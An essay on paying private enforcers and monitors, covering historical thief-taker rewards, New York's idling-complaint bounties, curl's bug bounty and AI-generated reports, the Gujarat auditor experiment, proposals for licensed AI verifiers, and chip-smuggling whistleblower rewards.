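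The legal historian Langbein argues that judges began letting defence lawyers cross-examine witnesses in felony trials in the 1730s partly because reward-seekers might give false evidence. In a later trial, the defence lawyer William Garrow asked a thief-taker, "What is the price of the blood of these men, if they are convicted?" The jury acquitted the defendants.

Parliament did not abolish the £40 rewards until 1818, decades after the McDaniel scandal. In the pre-scandal periods that Clayton and Shoemaker sampled, the government paid about 117 of these rewards a year. In the early 1780s it paid about 300 a year. Parliament ended the rewards partly because they had made juries reluctant to convict. A bounty can protect guilty defendants in this way, because it gives jurors a reason to suspect that any witness is testifying for the money.

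### Waiting for a bigger offence

The government paid officers £40 for a robber and nothing for a pickpocket. James Hardy Vaux, a convict who compiled a dictionary of criminal slang in 1812, wrote that officers would leave a petty thief alone until he "weighs his weight", meaning until he committed a capital crime and they could share the £40. Vaux was hostile to the police, but his account fits the way the government paid them.

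Whistleblowers' rewards grow with the fraud, which gives them a reason to delay reporting, and they have even more reason to wait when small cases earn nothing. The SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so an employee who knows of violations that would bring $800,000 in penalties gets nothing for reporting them now. If she waits until the penalties would reach $1.2 million, she could get $120,000 to $360,000.

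Such a minimum is still a sensible way to keep out trivial cases. The state could reduce the temptation to wait by paying a small fixed sum for early reports of minor violations, or by basing a monitor's bounty on the harm done before he learned of the violation. The second method requires a reliable record of what he knew and when. A licensed monitor's sworn inspection log could provide one, but ordinary employees don't keep such logs.

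### Mass filing over technical breaches

American patent law forbids companies from trying to deceive the public by marking a product with a patent that doesn't cover it. Until 2011, anyone could sue over this and keep half of the fine, which could reach $500 per offence. Few people sued while courts usually treated a company's decision to use a false mark as one offence. In December 2009, a federal appeals court ruled in *Forest Group v. Bon Tool* that each falsely marked article was a separate offence.

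Hundreds of suits followed. Many concerned products still marked with expired patents because the manufacturer had kept using the same moulds. In *Pequignot v. Solo Cup*, a patent lawyer sued over more than 21 billion disposable cup lids, for which the maximum fine was over $10 trillion. He lost because the company had not meant to deceive anyone. Judges could have set the fine at a fraction of a cent per lid, but a company facing even a small chance of ruin had good reason to settle.

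Congress ended the rush of lawsuits in 2011. It let only the government sue for the fine, limited private suits to competitors who had suffered harm, and stopped treating it as a violation to mark a product with an expired patent. It applied the new rules to pending suits too.

The ruling had multiplied the possible reward for suing over the lids without making them any more harmful. A chip rule would invite the same rush if it counted every chip listed on a faulty form as a separate violation and paid a bounty for each.

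#### New York's idling trucks

New York City pays bounties for reports of engine idling, a minor offence that does real harm. Since the early 1970s, the city has banned drivers from running a parked vehicle's engine for more than three minutes, but for decades it barely enforced the ban. A 2018 law required its Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) to publicise a programme that rewards people for reporting idling trucks and buses, according to testimony on the New York State Senate website. Participants submit a video of the vehicle and get 25 per cent of the fine, or 50 per cent if they take the case to the city's hearing office themselves.

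Idling complaints in New York City rose from 9,070 in 2019 to 48,979 in 2022, according to the City of New York's *Mayor Adams Calls Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023). They reached 124,000 in 2024, and by then some people were making a living from the programme. The top earner has made $895,737, according to WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*.

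Most of the complaints are accurate. About two-thirds led DEP to issue a violation, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Reverses Course and Bans More Idling Near Schools and Parks* (2024). Meyer (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that the hearing office finds the accused company guilty 90 per cent of the time. If both figures still hold, about 60 per cent of complaints end in a penalty. The videos probably explain the high rate, since an engine running for three minutes is easy to film.

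There is less evidence about how much cleaner the air is. One participant estimated that idling in his area was down to about 20 per cent, but he was defending a programme that pays him (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Efraim Rosenbaum on the Citizens Air Complaint Program*, 2024). DEP also used the fines to get several armoured-car companies to promise electric vehicles, though some broke the promise.

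The complaints are easy to file but take officials a lot of time to process. DEP had 65 air and noise inspectors in 2024, and 15 of them were reviewing videos and preparing summonses, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges faced by DEP inspectors and limitations of current enforcement methods* (2024). In January 2025 DEP received 18,000 complaints. One person sent 1,700 in a single day and stood to earn about $150,000. Rohit Aggarwala, then the head of DEP, said this work was displacing enforcement against noise and dust, as well as enforcement in disadvantaged neighbourhoods that sent in few idling complaints, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources* (2025). He was arguing for changes to the programme, so he had a reason to stress its drawbacks, but the number of inspectors reviewing videos supports his claim.

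Companies have also learned to delay. A case typically takes at least 15 months to reach a hearing, and Meyer reports that companies had postponed 2,563 of the 13,837 hearings scheduled over one month in summer 2026. One shuttle-bus operator had paid the fines for only two of the 84 violations the hearing office had found it guilty of. Even many accurate complaints don't deter a company that never pays its fines. The city can collect when it tries, though, and it recovered more than $9 million from Amazon, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026).

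City politicians disagree about what to do. A 2024 bill would have halved the bounty and let DEP ban people who broke a code of conduct, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024). The same sponsor's new bill, *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026), would change the reward rates, set filing deadlines and give violators some way to fix the problem. The Council's speaker wants higher maximum fines, which could also increase the bounties. The Council postponed a June hearing on both bills to October.

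Bus and trucking companies would rather end the programme. Both industries have sued the city, and two members of Congress have proposed a federal ban on the bounties, according to Meyer (2026), in *'Pay-to-Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement*. In an earlier case, popular resistance to paid informers made London's 1736 Gin Act almost useless, according to London Lives, a website on the city's history.

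### When AI writes the reports

New Yorkers still have to stand in the street and film a truck, but AI can make reporting easier than that, as software projects have found. Many of these projects pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. The reporter isn't accusing anyone of breaking the law, but someone still has to check every report.

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and has perhaps thirty billion installations, including on phones, cars and televisions. Its bounty programme began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) why the project was stopping the programme on 31 January. More than 15 per cent of reports had described a real security flaw in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent did in 2025. Many of the rest were what he called "AI slop",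 which took time to disprove.

Stenberg had already tried milder remedies. When he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the technology news site LWN. People he banned could open new accounts, though public ridicule helped a little.

Reports fell after the bounty ended, but by April 2026 they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share describing real security flaws had returned to 15 or 16 per cent (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). In October, Stenberg said that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

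It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from ending the bounty, because AI tools were getting better at the same time and curl twice changed the website it used for reports. Money alone can't explain the earlier flood of reports either, because other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise. The later reports do show that people will report large numbers of flaws without being paid when the flaws are easy enough to find.

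AI has now found serious flaws in curl, including one reported by Anthropic that the project rated as high severity. That report led curl to join the company's free scanning service (Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] November 14, 2026*). The service's first email listed 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the curl team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw it described (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed.

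Forty-one of the 45 reports therefore identified a real problem, but most of those problems were minor. Better AI has reduced false reports but left curl's maintainers with more true ones than they can comfortably handle. They accepted no reports in July (*curl summer of bliss* (2026)). Since late October they have asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess them (Stenberg (2026), *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

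A monitor could use AI in the same way to compare millions of shipping records and find every mismatched address. Most of the mismatches would be real, but very few would involve smuggling.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 firms violate a rule, and a monitor's test catches 90 per cent of violators but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other firms. The test flags 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 innocent firms, so only about 15 per cent of its 585 flags are correct.

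The monitor may still want to file all 585 claims. If the bounty is $50,000 and filing costs $500, a claim breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of success. Filing them all would cost $292,500 and earn $4.5 million in bounties.

As more firms comply, a larger share of the test's flags are false alarms. If only ten firms violate the rule, the test flags nine of them and about 500 innocent firms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are right. A monitor would still profit from filing a claim against every flagged firm. Officials would then have to check more than 500 claims to find nine violators, and hundreds of innocent firms would have to defend themselves.

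#### Charging for rejected claims

The state could charge monitors for claims that it rejects. Becker and Stigler's proposal that losing enforcers pay the defendant's legal expenses would have a similar effect. A monitor who cares only about the average result will file if the chance of success is at least:

(filing cost + charge) ÷ (bounty + charge)

With a $10,000 charge, the monitor breaks even if 17.5 per cent of its flags are right ($10,500 ÷ $60,000). Only 15 per cent are right, so it would lose money by filing them all.

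The monitor would do better to check the 585 flagged firms before filing claims. Suppose it has a second test that is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes. That test flags 81 of the violators and about 25 innocent firms, so the monitor files about 106 claims, of which 77 per cent are right.

| | Claims filed | Correct claims | Monitor's profit with no charge | Monitor's profit with a $10,000 charge |
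|---|---|---|---|---|
| File every flag | 585 | 90 | $4.21m | –$0.74m |
| File only after a second test | 106 | 81 | $4.00m | $3.75m |

These profits leave out the cost of the tests. Without the charge, the monitor wouldn't use the second test even if it were free, because the test misses nine violators worth $450,000 in bounties and saves only about $240,000 in filing costs. With the charge, the monitor would pay up to $3.75 million for the second test, or about $6,400 per flagged firm. The charge moves the work of sorting claims from officials to the monitor, but it also lets nine more violators escape.

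A penalty for failed claims does not deter people from reporting trivial breaches or staging crimes, because those claims succeed. A state that wants fewer idling complaints or postcode claims has to pay less for them or charge for reviewing every claim, including the correct ones.

#### Who can afford to be wrong

A charge for rejected claims also deters honest people who can't afford to lose. Suppose a warehouse clerk has documents that give her an even chance of winning the $50,000 bounty. On average she would gain $19,500 by filing. But if she has only $3,000 in savings, she can't risk a $10,000 charge. A monitoring firm with a hundred such claims can treat the charge as a business expense. The charge would favour outside firms over insiders, who often have the best evidence of what a smuggler knew.

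The problem is worse with large bounties. If a chip whistleblower could earn $20 million, a $10,000 charge would hardly matter, because a claim would be worth filing even with about a one-in-2,000 chance of success. Raising that minimum chance to 17.5 per cent would take a charge of about $4.2 million, which almost no employee could pay.

Stenberg rejected a small fee for reporting flaws in curl, partly because it would keep some people from reporting real flaws. He also thought collecting payments and handling refunds across many countries would be too much work. A state that charged such a fee could waive it for a person's first claim, or for any claim that was reasonable when she made it, though officials would then have to decide which claims were reasonable.

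It could also limit how many claims each person may have open at once. Curl now allows each contributor two open proposed code changes at a time (Stenberg (2026), in *\[Daniel's week\] October 24, 2026*). A limit treats rich and poor alike and makes people choose their best claims. Someone online can get around it by opening more accounts, but this would be harder for a licensed monitor whose owners the state had checked.

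Some weak suspicions are still worth reporting. A 10 per cent chance that a $100 million shipment is going to China would justify a phone call from an official, even though a monitor facing the $10,000 charge would not file a $50,000 claim on those odds. People should therefore be able to report a suspicion without facing the charge if they give up the bounty. New York lets people who don't want a reward report idling vehicles anonymously, according to NYC DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program*.

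## Who pays and checks the monitors

A charge for rejected claims discourages monitors from reporting too much, but it doesn't stop them from staying silent to please the firms they inspect. This capture is most likely when the firm chooses and pays the monitor, because a firm that dislikes one report can hire someone else to write the next.

Monitors who live on bounties also have a reason to lobby for rules that firms break often and that take little work to enforce. They might, for example, push for a law that counts every chip on a faulty export form as a separate violation. Critics of commercial bail make a similar complaint about bond companies.

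Governments can come to depend on the money that private enforcers bring in. French tax farmers were hard to dismiss because the Crown relied on their loans. A government that expected $300 million a year in fines from chip smugglers would have a related problem, because better compliance would leave it short of revenue. It could reduce its dependence on fines by funding enforcement from general taxes or registration fees, which companies owe whether or not they break the law.

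### Polluters who hired their own auditors

The best evidence on monitors who depend on the firms they inspect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 it has required factories that could pollute heavily to get a yearly private environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state pollution board. The system has safeguards. Auditors need a new certificate from the board every two years, no audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

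*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent inspectors found that 59 per cent did.

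Duflo and colleagues then ran an experiment with the board, covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They let 240 randomly chosen plants hire auditors as usual. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

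In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
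| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

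About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are given less weight.

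Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations, since honest reports made little difference to plants that had no serious penalty to fear. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times.

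Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The same plants got every change, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised that change. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the people doing the repeat checks might have started colluding with the auditors. Each year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit.

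The accuracy bonus paid these auditors for readings that agreed with a second measurement, whether the plant was clean or dirty. They earned nothing extra for finding a violation. A bounty would have given them a reason to exaggerate.

### Private regulators for AI companies

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against government limits. Several proposals for AI would let private monitors decide much more, because supporters think officials know too little about AI to write detailed rules.

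The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, explain that governments would set targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one to show that they met the targets. The regulators might be able to fine companies or revoke their licences. Competition among the regulators is supposed to produce better ways of detecting unsafe behaviour.

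In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify that AI companies met a high standard of care. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several bodies to compete, and thinks a traditional regulator would adapt too slowly. He would also have them oversee whole companies instead of individual models, since companies now update their models almost every week.

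Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, calls the private monitors it proposes independent verification organisations. In Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, governments would set the safety outcomes and license groups of experts to verify that AI products meet them. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot, according to Weil's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026).

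The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a similar federal bill from July, would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and propose the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. The department would have to approve these benchmarks and methods, but a verifier could still propose tests that were cheap to run or that only it could sell.

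### Auditors or insurers

Under these plans, the AI company would typically choose its verifier and pay it an ordinary fee. Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this is a serious flaw. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and competition makes this worse because developers can look for the most lenient one. Weil compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. If certification also protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has less reason to reduce any risk that the verifier doesn't check.

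Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that if officials knew enough to judge the verifiers' work, there would be much less need for verifiers. He underestimates how much easier checking a sample is than doing all the work. In Gujarat, repeat checks on only a fifth of readings were part of a package of reforms that made auditors much more honest.

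Officials would still need some expertise of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. An earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for the Center.

Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, a respected private organisation that manufacturers pay to test their electrical products. Weil notes that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they lost money when buildings burned down. Today, manufacturers' customers insist on safe products because they would be the ones hurt. That pressure may be weaker for AI, because a dangerous model may harm people who never bought or used it.

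Fathom accepts part of Weil's argument. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal because developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licensing or conflict-of-interest rules. The FRONTIER Act has both, but developers would still do the hiring. An article in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do hire the auditor, so the comparison also supports Weil.

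Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm the developer caused, so it would lose money if it judged the risks too leniently and lose the client if it charged too much. Insurers can also have more reason to prevent harm than their clients do, according to a LawAI post. For example, a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood benefits when one owner makes a house fire-resistant, because the neighbours' houses become safer too.

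Insurers may not want the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. A few large AI developers might be easier to inspect than thousands of businesses that use AI, but insurers would need something like a verifier to do it.

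Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover. He wants public oversight of those risks, but that oversight would require some of the government expertise he hoped insurance would make unnecessary. Liability insurance would also do little about compute diversion, because a victim could rarely trace harm to a particular shipment of chips and sue the company that sold it.

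Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a simpler way to separate monitors from the companies they assess. A common fund would choose and pay the assessors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would remove the assessors' reason to please a client, but the fund would still have to decide what to reward.

### Why bounties can discourage good monitoring

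Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay private monitors. One is a bounty for each unsafe company a monitor catches. The other, which they call a "vigilant" incentive, is a retainer that the government takes back if the monitor misses an unsafe company.

In the model, a monitor first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. Investing costs 1 unit and lets the monitor catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies; otherwise it catches none. AI companies see the monitor's choice and then decide how to behave. Skipping safety work helps a company beat its rivals to market but risks a disaster. If the monitor catches an unsafe company, the company is slowed down.

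In their main example, the bounty and the retainer are each worth 1.2 units. The monitor's profit then depends on what the companies do:

| AI companies' behaviour | Bounty, monitor invests | Bounty, monitor doesn't invest | Retainer, monitor invests | Retainer, monitor doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the monitor has invested | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

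The most important companies are those that behave safely only when they face a good monitor. If the government pays bounties, a monitor that invests scares these companies into behaving safely, so it has nobody to catch and loses its whole investment. A monitor on a retainer keeps its pay when companies behave safely, so it makes a profit of 0.2. If it hadn't invested, the companies would have been unsafe, and it would have failed to catch them and lost its pay.

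The example makes bounties look slightly worse than they are, because a bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the monitor's costs even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 (1 ÷ 0.6) would cover them. But a monitor that deters every violation earns nothing, however large the bounty. This is a version of Polinsky's result that good deterrence leaves private enforcers with too little income.

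Bova and colleagues also calculated what would happen over time if 50 monitors and 50 AI companies tended to copy whoever was doing best. With bounties, the monitors stopped investing and the companies behaved as they would without monitors. With retainers, many monitors invested and unsafe behaviour became less common. Some monitors still became complacent, because a monitor earns 1.2 by doing nothing and only 0.2 by investing when companies are safe out of habit.

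They advise against very generous retainers, which can lead monitors to slow down companies whose work is worth the risk. They also warn that bounties would encourage monitors to exaggerate and would make adversaries of AI companies, where many safety advocates work.

#### What the government has to know

The case against bounties depends on companies knowing how good their monitor is. An AI developer probably would know after months of dealing with the same inspectors, but a smuggler may not know who is watching a shipment. If violators can't tell good monitors from bad ones, a monitor can secretly invest in better detection and collect bounties from people who didn't expect to be caught, at least until smuggling becomes rare.

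The case for retainers depends on the government discovering every violation that a monitor misses. If it discovers only some of them, and companies behave safely only when they face a good monitor, investing pays only when:

retainer × chance of discovering a miss > cost of good monitoring

A retainer of 1.2 times the cost of good monitoring is enough only if the government discovers more than 83 per cent of misses. If it discovers one in ten, the retainer has to be more than ten times that cost.

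A surety bond would be cheaper for the government. With the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, a monitor with a retainer of 1.2 would need to forfeit a further 8.8 for each miss discovered. But even a good monitor in this model misses 40 per cent of unsafe companies, and few firms would want a monitoring licence if bad luck could bankrupt them. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this might make monitors reluctant to take part. Their model also leaves out collusion between monitors and AI companies.

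The paper contains no real-world test. Gujarat's second year comes fairly close, because auditors were paid regardless of what they found, but those whose readings proved least accurate in repeat checks earned a third less than the best. Reporting seems to have improved. But officials could discover an auditor's mistakes by measuring the same chimney again, and there is no equally simple way to discover that a monitor has overlooked a dangerous AI model.

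### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It applies to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who finds a violation therefore can't sue over it.

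The developer hires and pays the auditor. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other. It also forbids the developer to make any payment depend on the results, such as a bonus for a clean report. But a developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

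The Senate's audit rules don't provide for certified auditors, compulsory rotation or repeat checks. Gujarat already had certified auditors and compulsory rotation before the experiment, but its auditors still falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

There are some reasons to expect better results in Illinois. Developers must publish their auditor's report within 30 days, so outsiders can look for mistakes. The law also covers only a few companies, which journalists and researchers already watch closely. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when the market is concentrated, but add that this has not been enough to keep American auditors reliable. But developers may redact the reports to protect trade secrets and security. Under the Senate version, even the state's copy could be redacted, which would make it harder for officials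 to check the auditor's work.

The audit also checks only whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer writes this framework itself. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom calls instead for "an independent crash test of the products themselves". Such tests would require more skill than checking whether a company followed its own procedures. There is only about a year and a half to build the expertise needed for even the simpler audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

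### Assigning, testing and replacing monitors

A state could follow Gujarat and assign monitors at random, so that no firm could choose a lenient one. An auditor may need months to learn how an AI developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated audits. When there are only a few developers and monitors, random assignment matters less than making sure a developer can't refuse its monitor. More than one monitor should be able to discover a violation, because a sole monitor is the easiest to bribe.

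#### Repeat inspections

In Gujarat, the people who repeated the measurements came from engineering colleges that could not audit the plants in the experiment, so they weren't competing for the auditors' business. A government could have its own inspectors, or a firm without a monitoring licence, recount chips.

Suppose inspectors recheck a fifth of all reports and catch every false one among them. A monitor who would lose $1 million if caught then has an expected loss of $200,000 from filing a false report. That is enough to deter a monitor from taking a small bribe, but not the $70 million that the Malaysian reseller in the earlier example could offer. Deterring that bribe would require a penalty of more than $350 million, which hardly any monitor could pay. The state should therefore check the other shipments at random but recheck every very large one, since a second count costs little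 compared with $100 million worth of chips.

#### Planted violations

A government that pays a retainer needs to know whether a monitor who reports nothing has looked. It could find out by planting violations. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper from 2012 in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to plant changes in their own study because pollution already varied unpredictably.

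To test monitors of chip rules, officials could arrange for five data centres to leave some servers off their registers. A monitor who made no inspections would miss all five violations, while one who normally catches 60 per cent of violations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of missing them all (0.4⁵). The state could also pay bounties for finding these planted violations, which would give monitors some income even when every firm obeyed the law.

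Employees at the data centres might warn the monitor about a planted violation, so as few people as possible should know about it. These tests also show only whether monitors can find the kinds of cheating that officials have thought of.

#### Losing the licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This resembles taking back a retainer after a missed violation. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to check whether another verifier reached the same findings, and GAO would report every year on verifiers' independence from the industry.

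But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed. Their licence would then be almost all they had to lose, and it might not be worth much to a verifier already planning to leave the business.

The threat of punishment also has to be believable. Gujarat's board could already take away a dishonest auditor's certificate, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. If only two verifiers served the AI industry, officials would hesitate to close one, because its clients would have no monitor until the other hired enough staff. Smaller penalties, such as Gujarat's pay cuts for inaccurate auditors, are easier to impose every time a repeat inspection finds a mistake.

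## Paying for detected compute diversion

In May 2026 the US Senate voted to reward people who report chip smuggling. Whether the rewards would work depends on who sees the smuggling and whether the government can collect a fine from anyone involved.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly admitted for the first time that they were, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

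Nobody knows exactly how many chips have reached China. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, estimates that hundreds of thousands probably did over two years, worth billions of dollars. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that have each made deals worth more than $100 million. The documented cases are much smaller. Grunewald counts three from 2024 that together involved nearly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $230 million. A Chinese start-up founder guessed that year that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, none of them legally imported. If he was right, the three cases account for less than a tenth of the total.

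BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it by 23 per cent, to about $235 million, for 2026. The maximum civil penalty for one $100 million shipment would have exceeded the 2025 budget, but BIS rarely collects that much. IAPS puts the median annual total of civil and criminal penalties since 2011 at $29 million. Whistleblowers earning 10 to 30 per cent of every penalty in a median year would have shared $2.9 million to $8.7 million.

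### Who sees the chips go

In the simplest smuggling route, the one in the earlier example, a Malaysian reseller lies about the customer. Sales staff at the supplier and the reseller may know who the real customer is. A freight company handles the second shipment, though it may not know what is in the boxes. If the customer named on the form is a real data centre, its staff are also useful witnesses, because they know that the servers never arrived.

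In early 2025, Singapore's authorities acted on an anonymous tip and arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million worth of AI servers to China. IAPS takes the tip as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward, but the tipster could have been a competitor. The tip came before any American programme offered rewards specifically for export violations, so it shows that some people will report smuggling without such a programme.

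Outsiders can sometimes spot an implausible customer. In another case that Grunewald describes, smugglers sent servers containing nearly 9,000 H100s, worth about $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Anyone with the trade records might have questioned why a drug company needed them. Short sellers also look for such cases. Hindenburg Research, which bet against companies and then published its allegations, accused the California server maker Supermicro of supplying a distributor in Russia despite sanctions. Short sellers can profit from such investigations without a bounty, but they have no reason to investigate a reseller without publicly traded shares.

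Outsiders can see much less when computing power is rented. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American rules did not yet restrict such rentals. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS's November rule now covers some of these arrangements.

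The best evidence of remote access is in the data centre's accounts. Providers charge customers for each hour they use a chip, so their billing staff know how much computing power every customer has bought. Egan and Heim propose making providers verify large customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious customers, as banks do. The customer may still be a front company, in which case the person who negotiated the contract is a better witness than the person who sends the bills. A tip about remote access can do more good than a tip about smuggled chips, because the provider can cut the customer off the same day.

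Chip makers see part of every diversion route, but they profit from the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a customer may have innocent reasons to keep a supplier out of its buildings. But Megaspeed's resistance was a warning sign that few people outside the two companies could have known about, and an Nvidia employee could have reported it to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

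Huang also had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving her any confidential information and wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Even if this is true, a supplier's chief executive is not the right person to judge a customer to whom he is so close. A state could forbid licensed monitors to have such ties.

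### How TechInsights exposed Huawei's supplier

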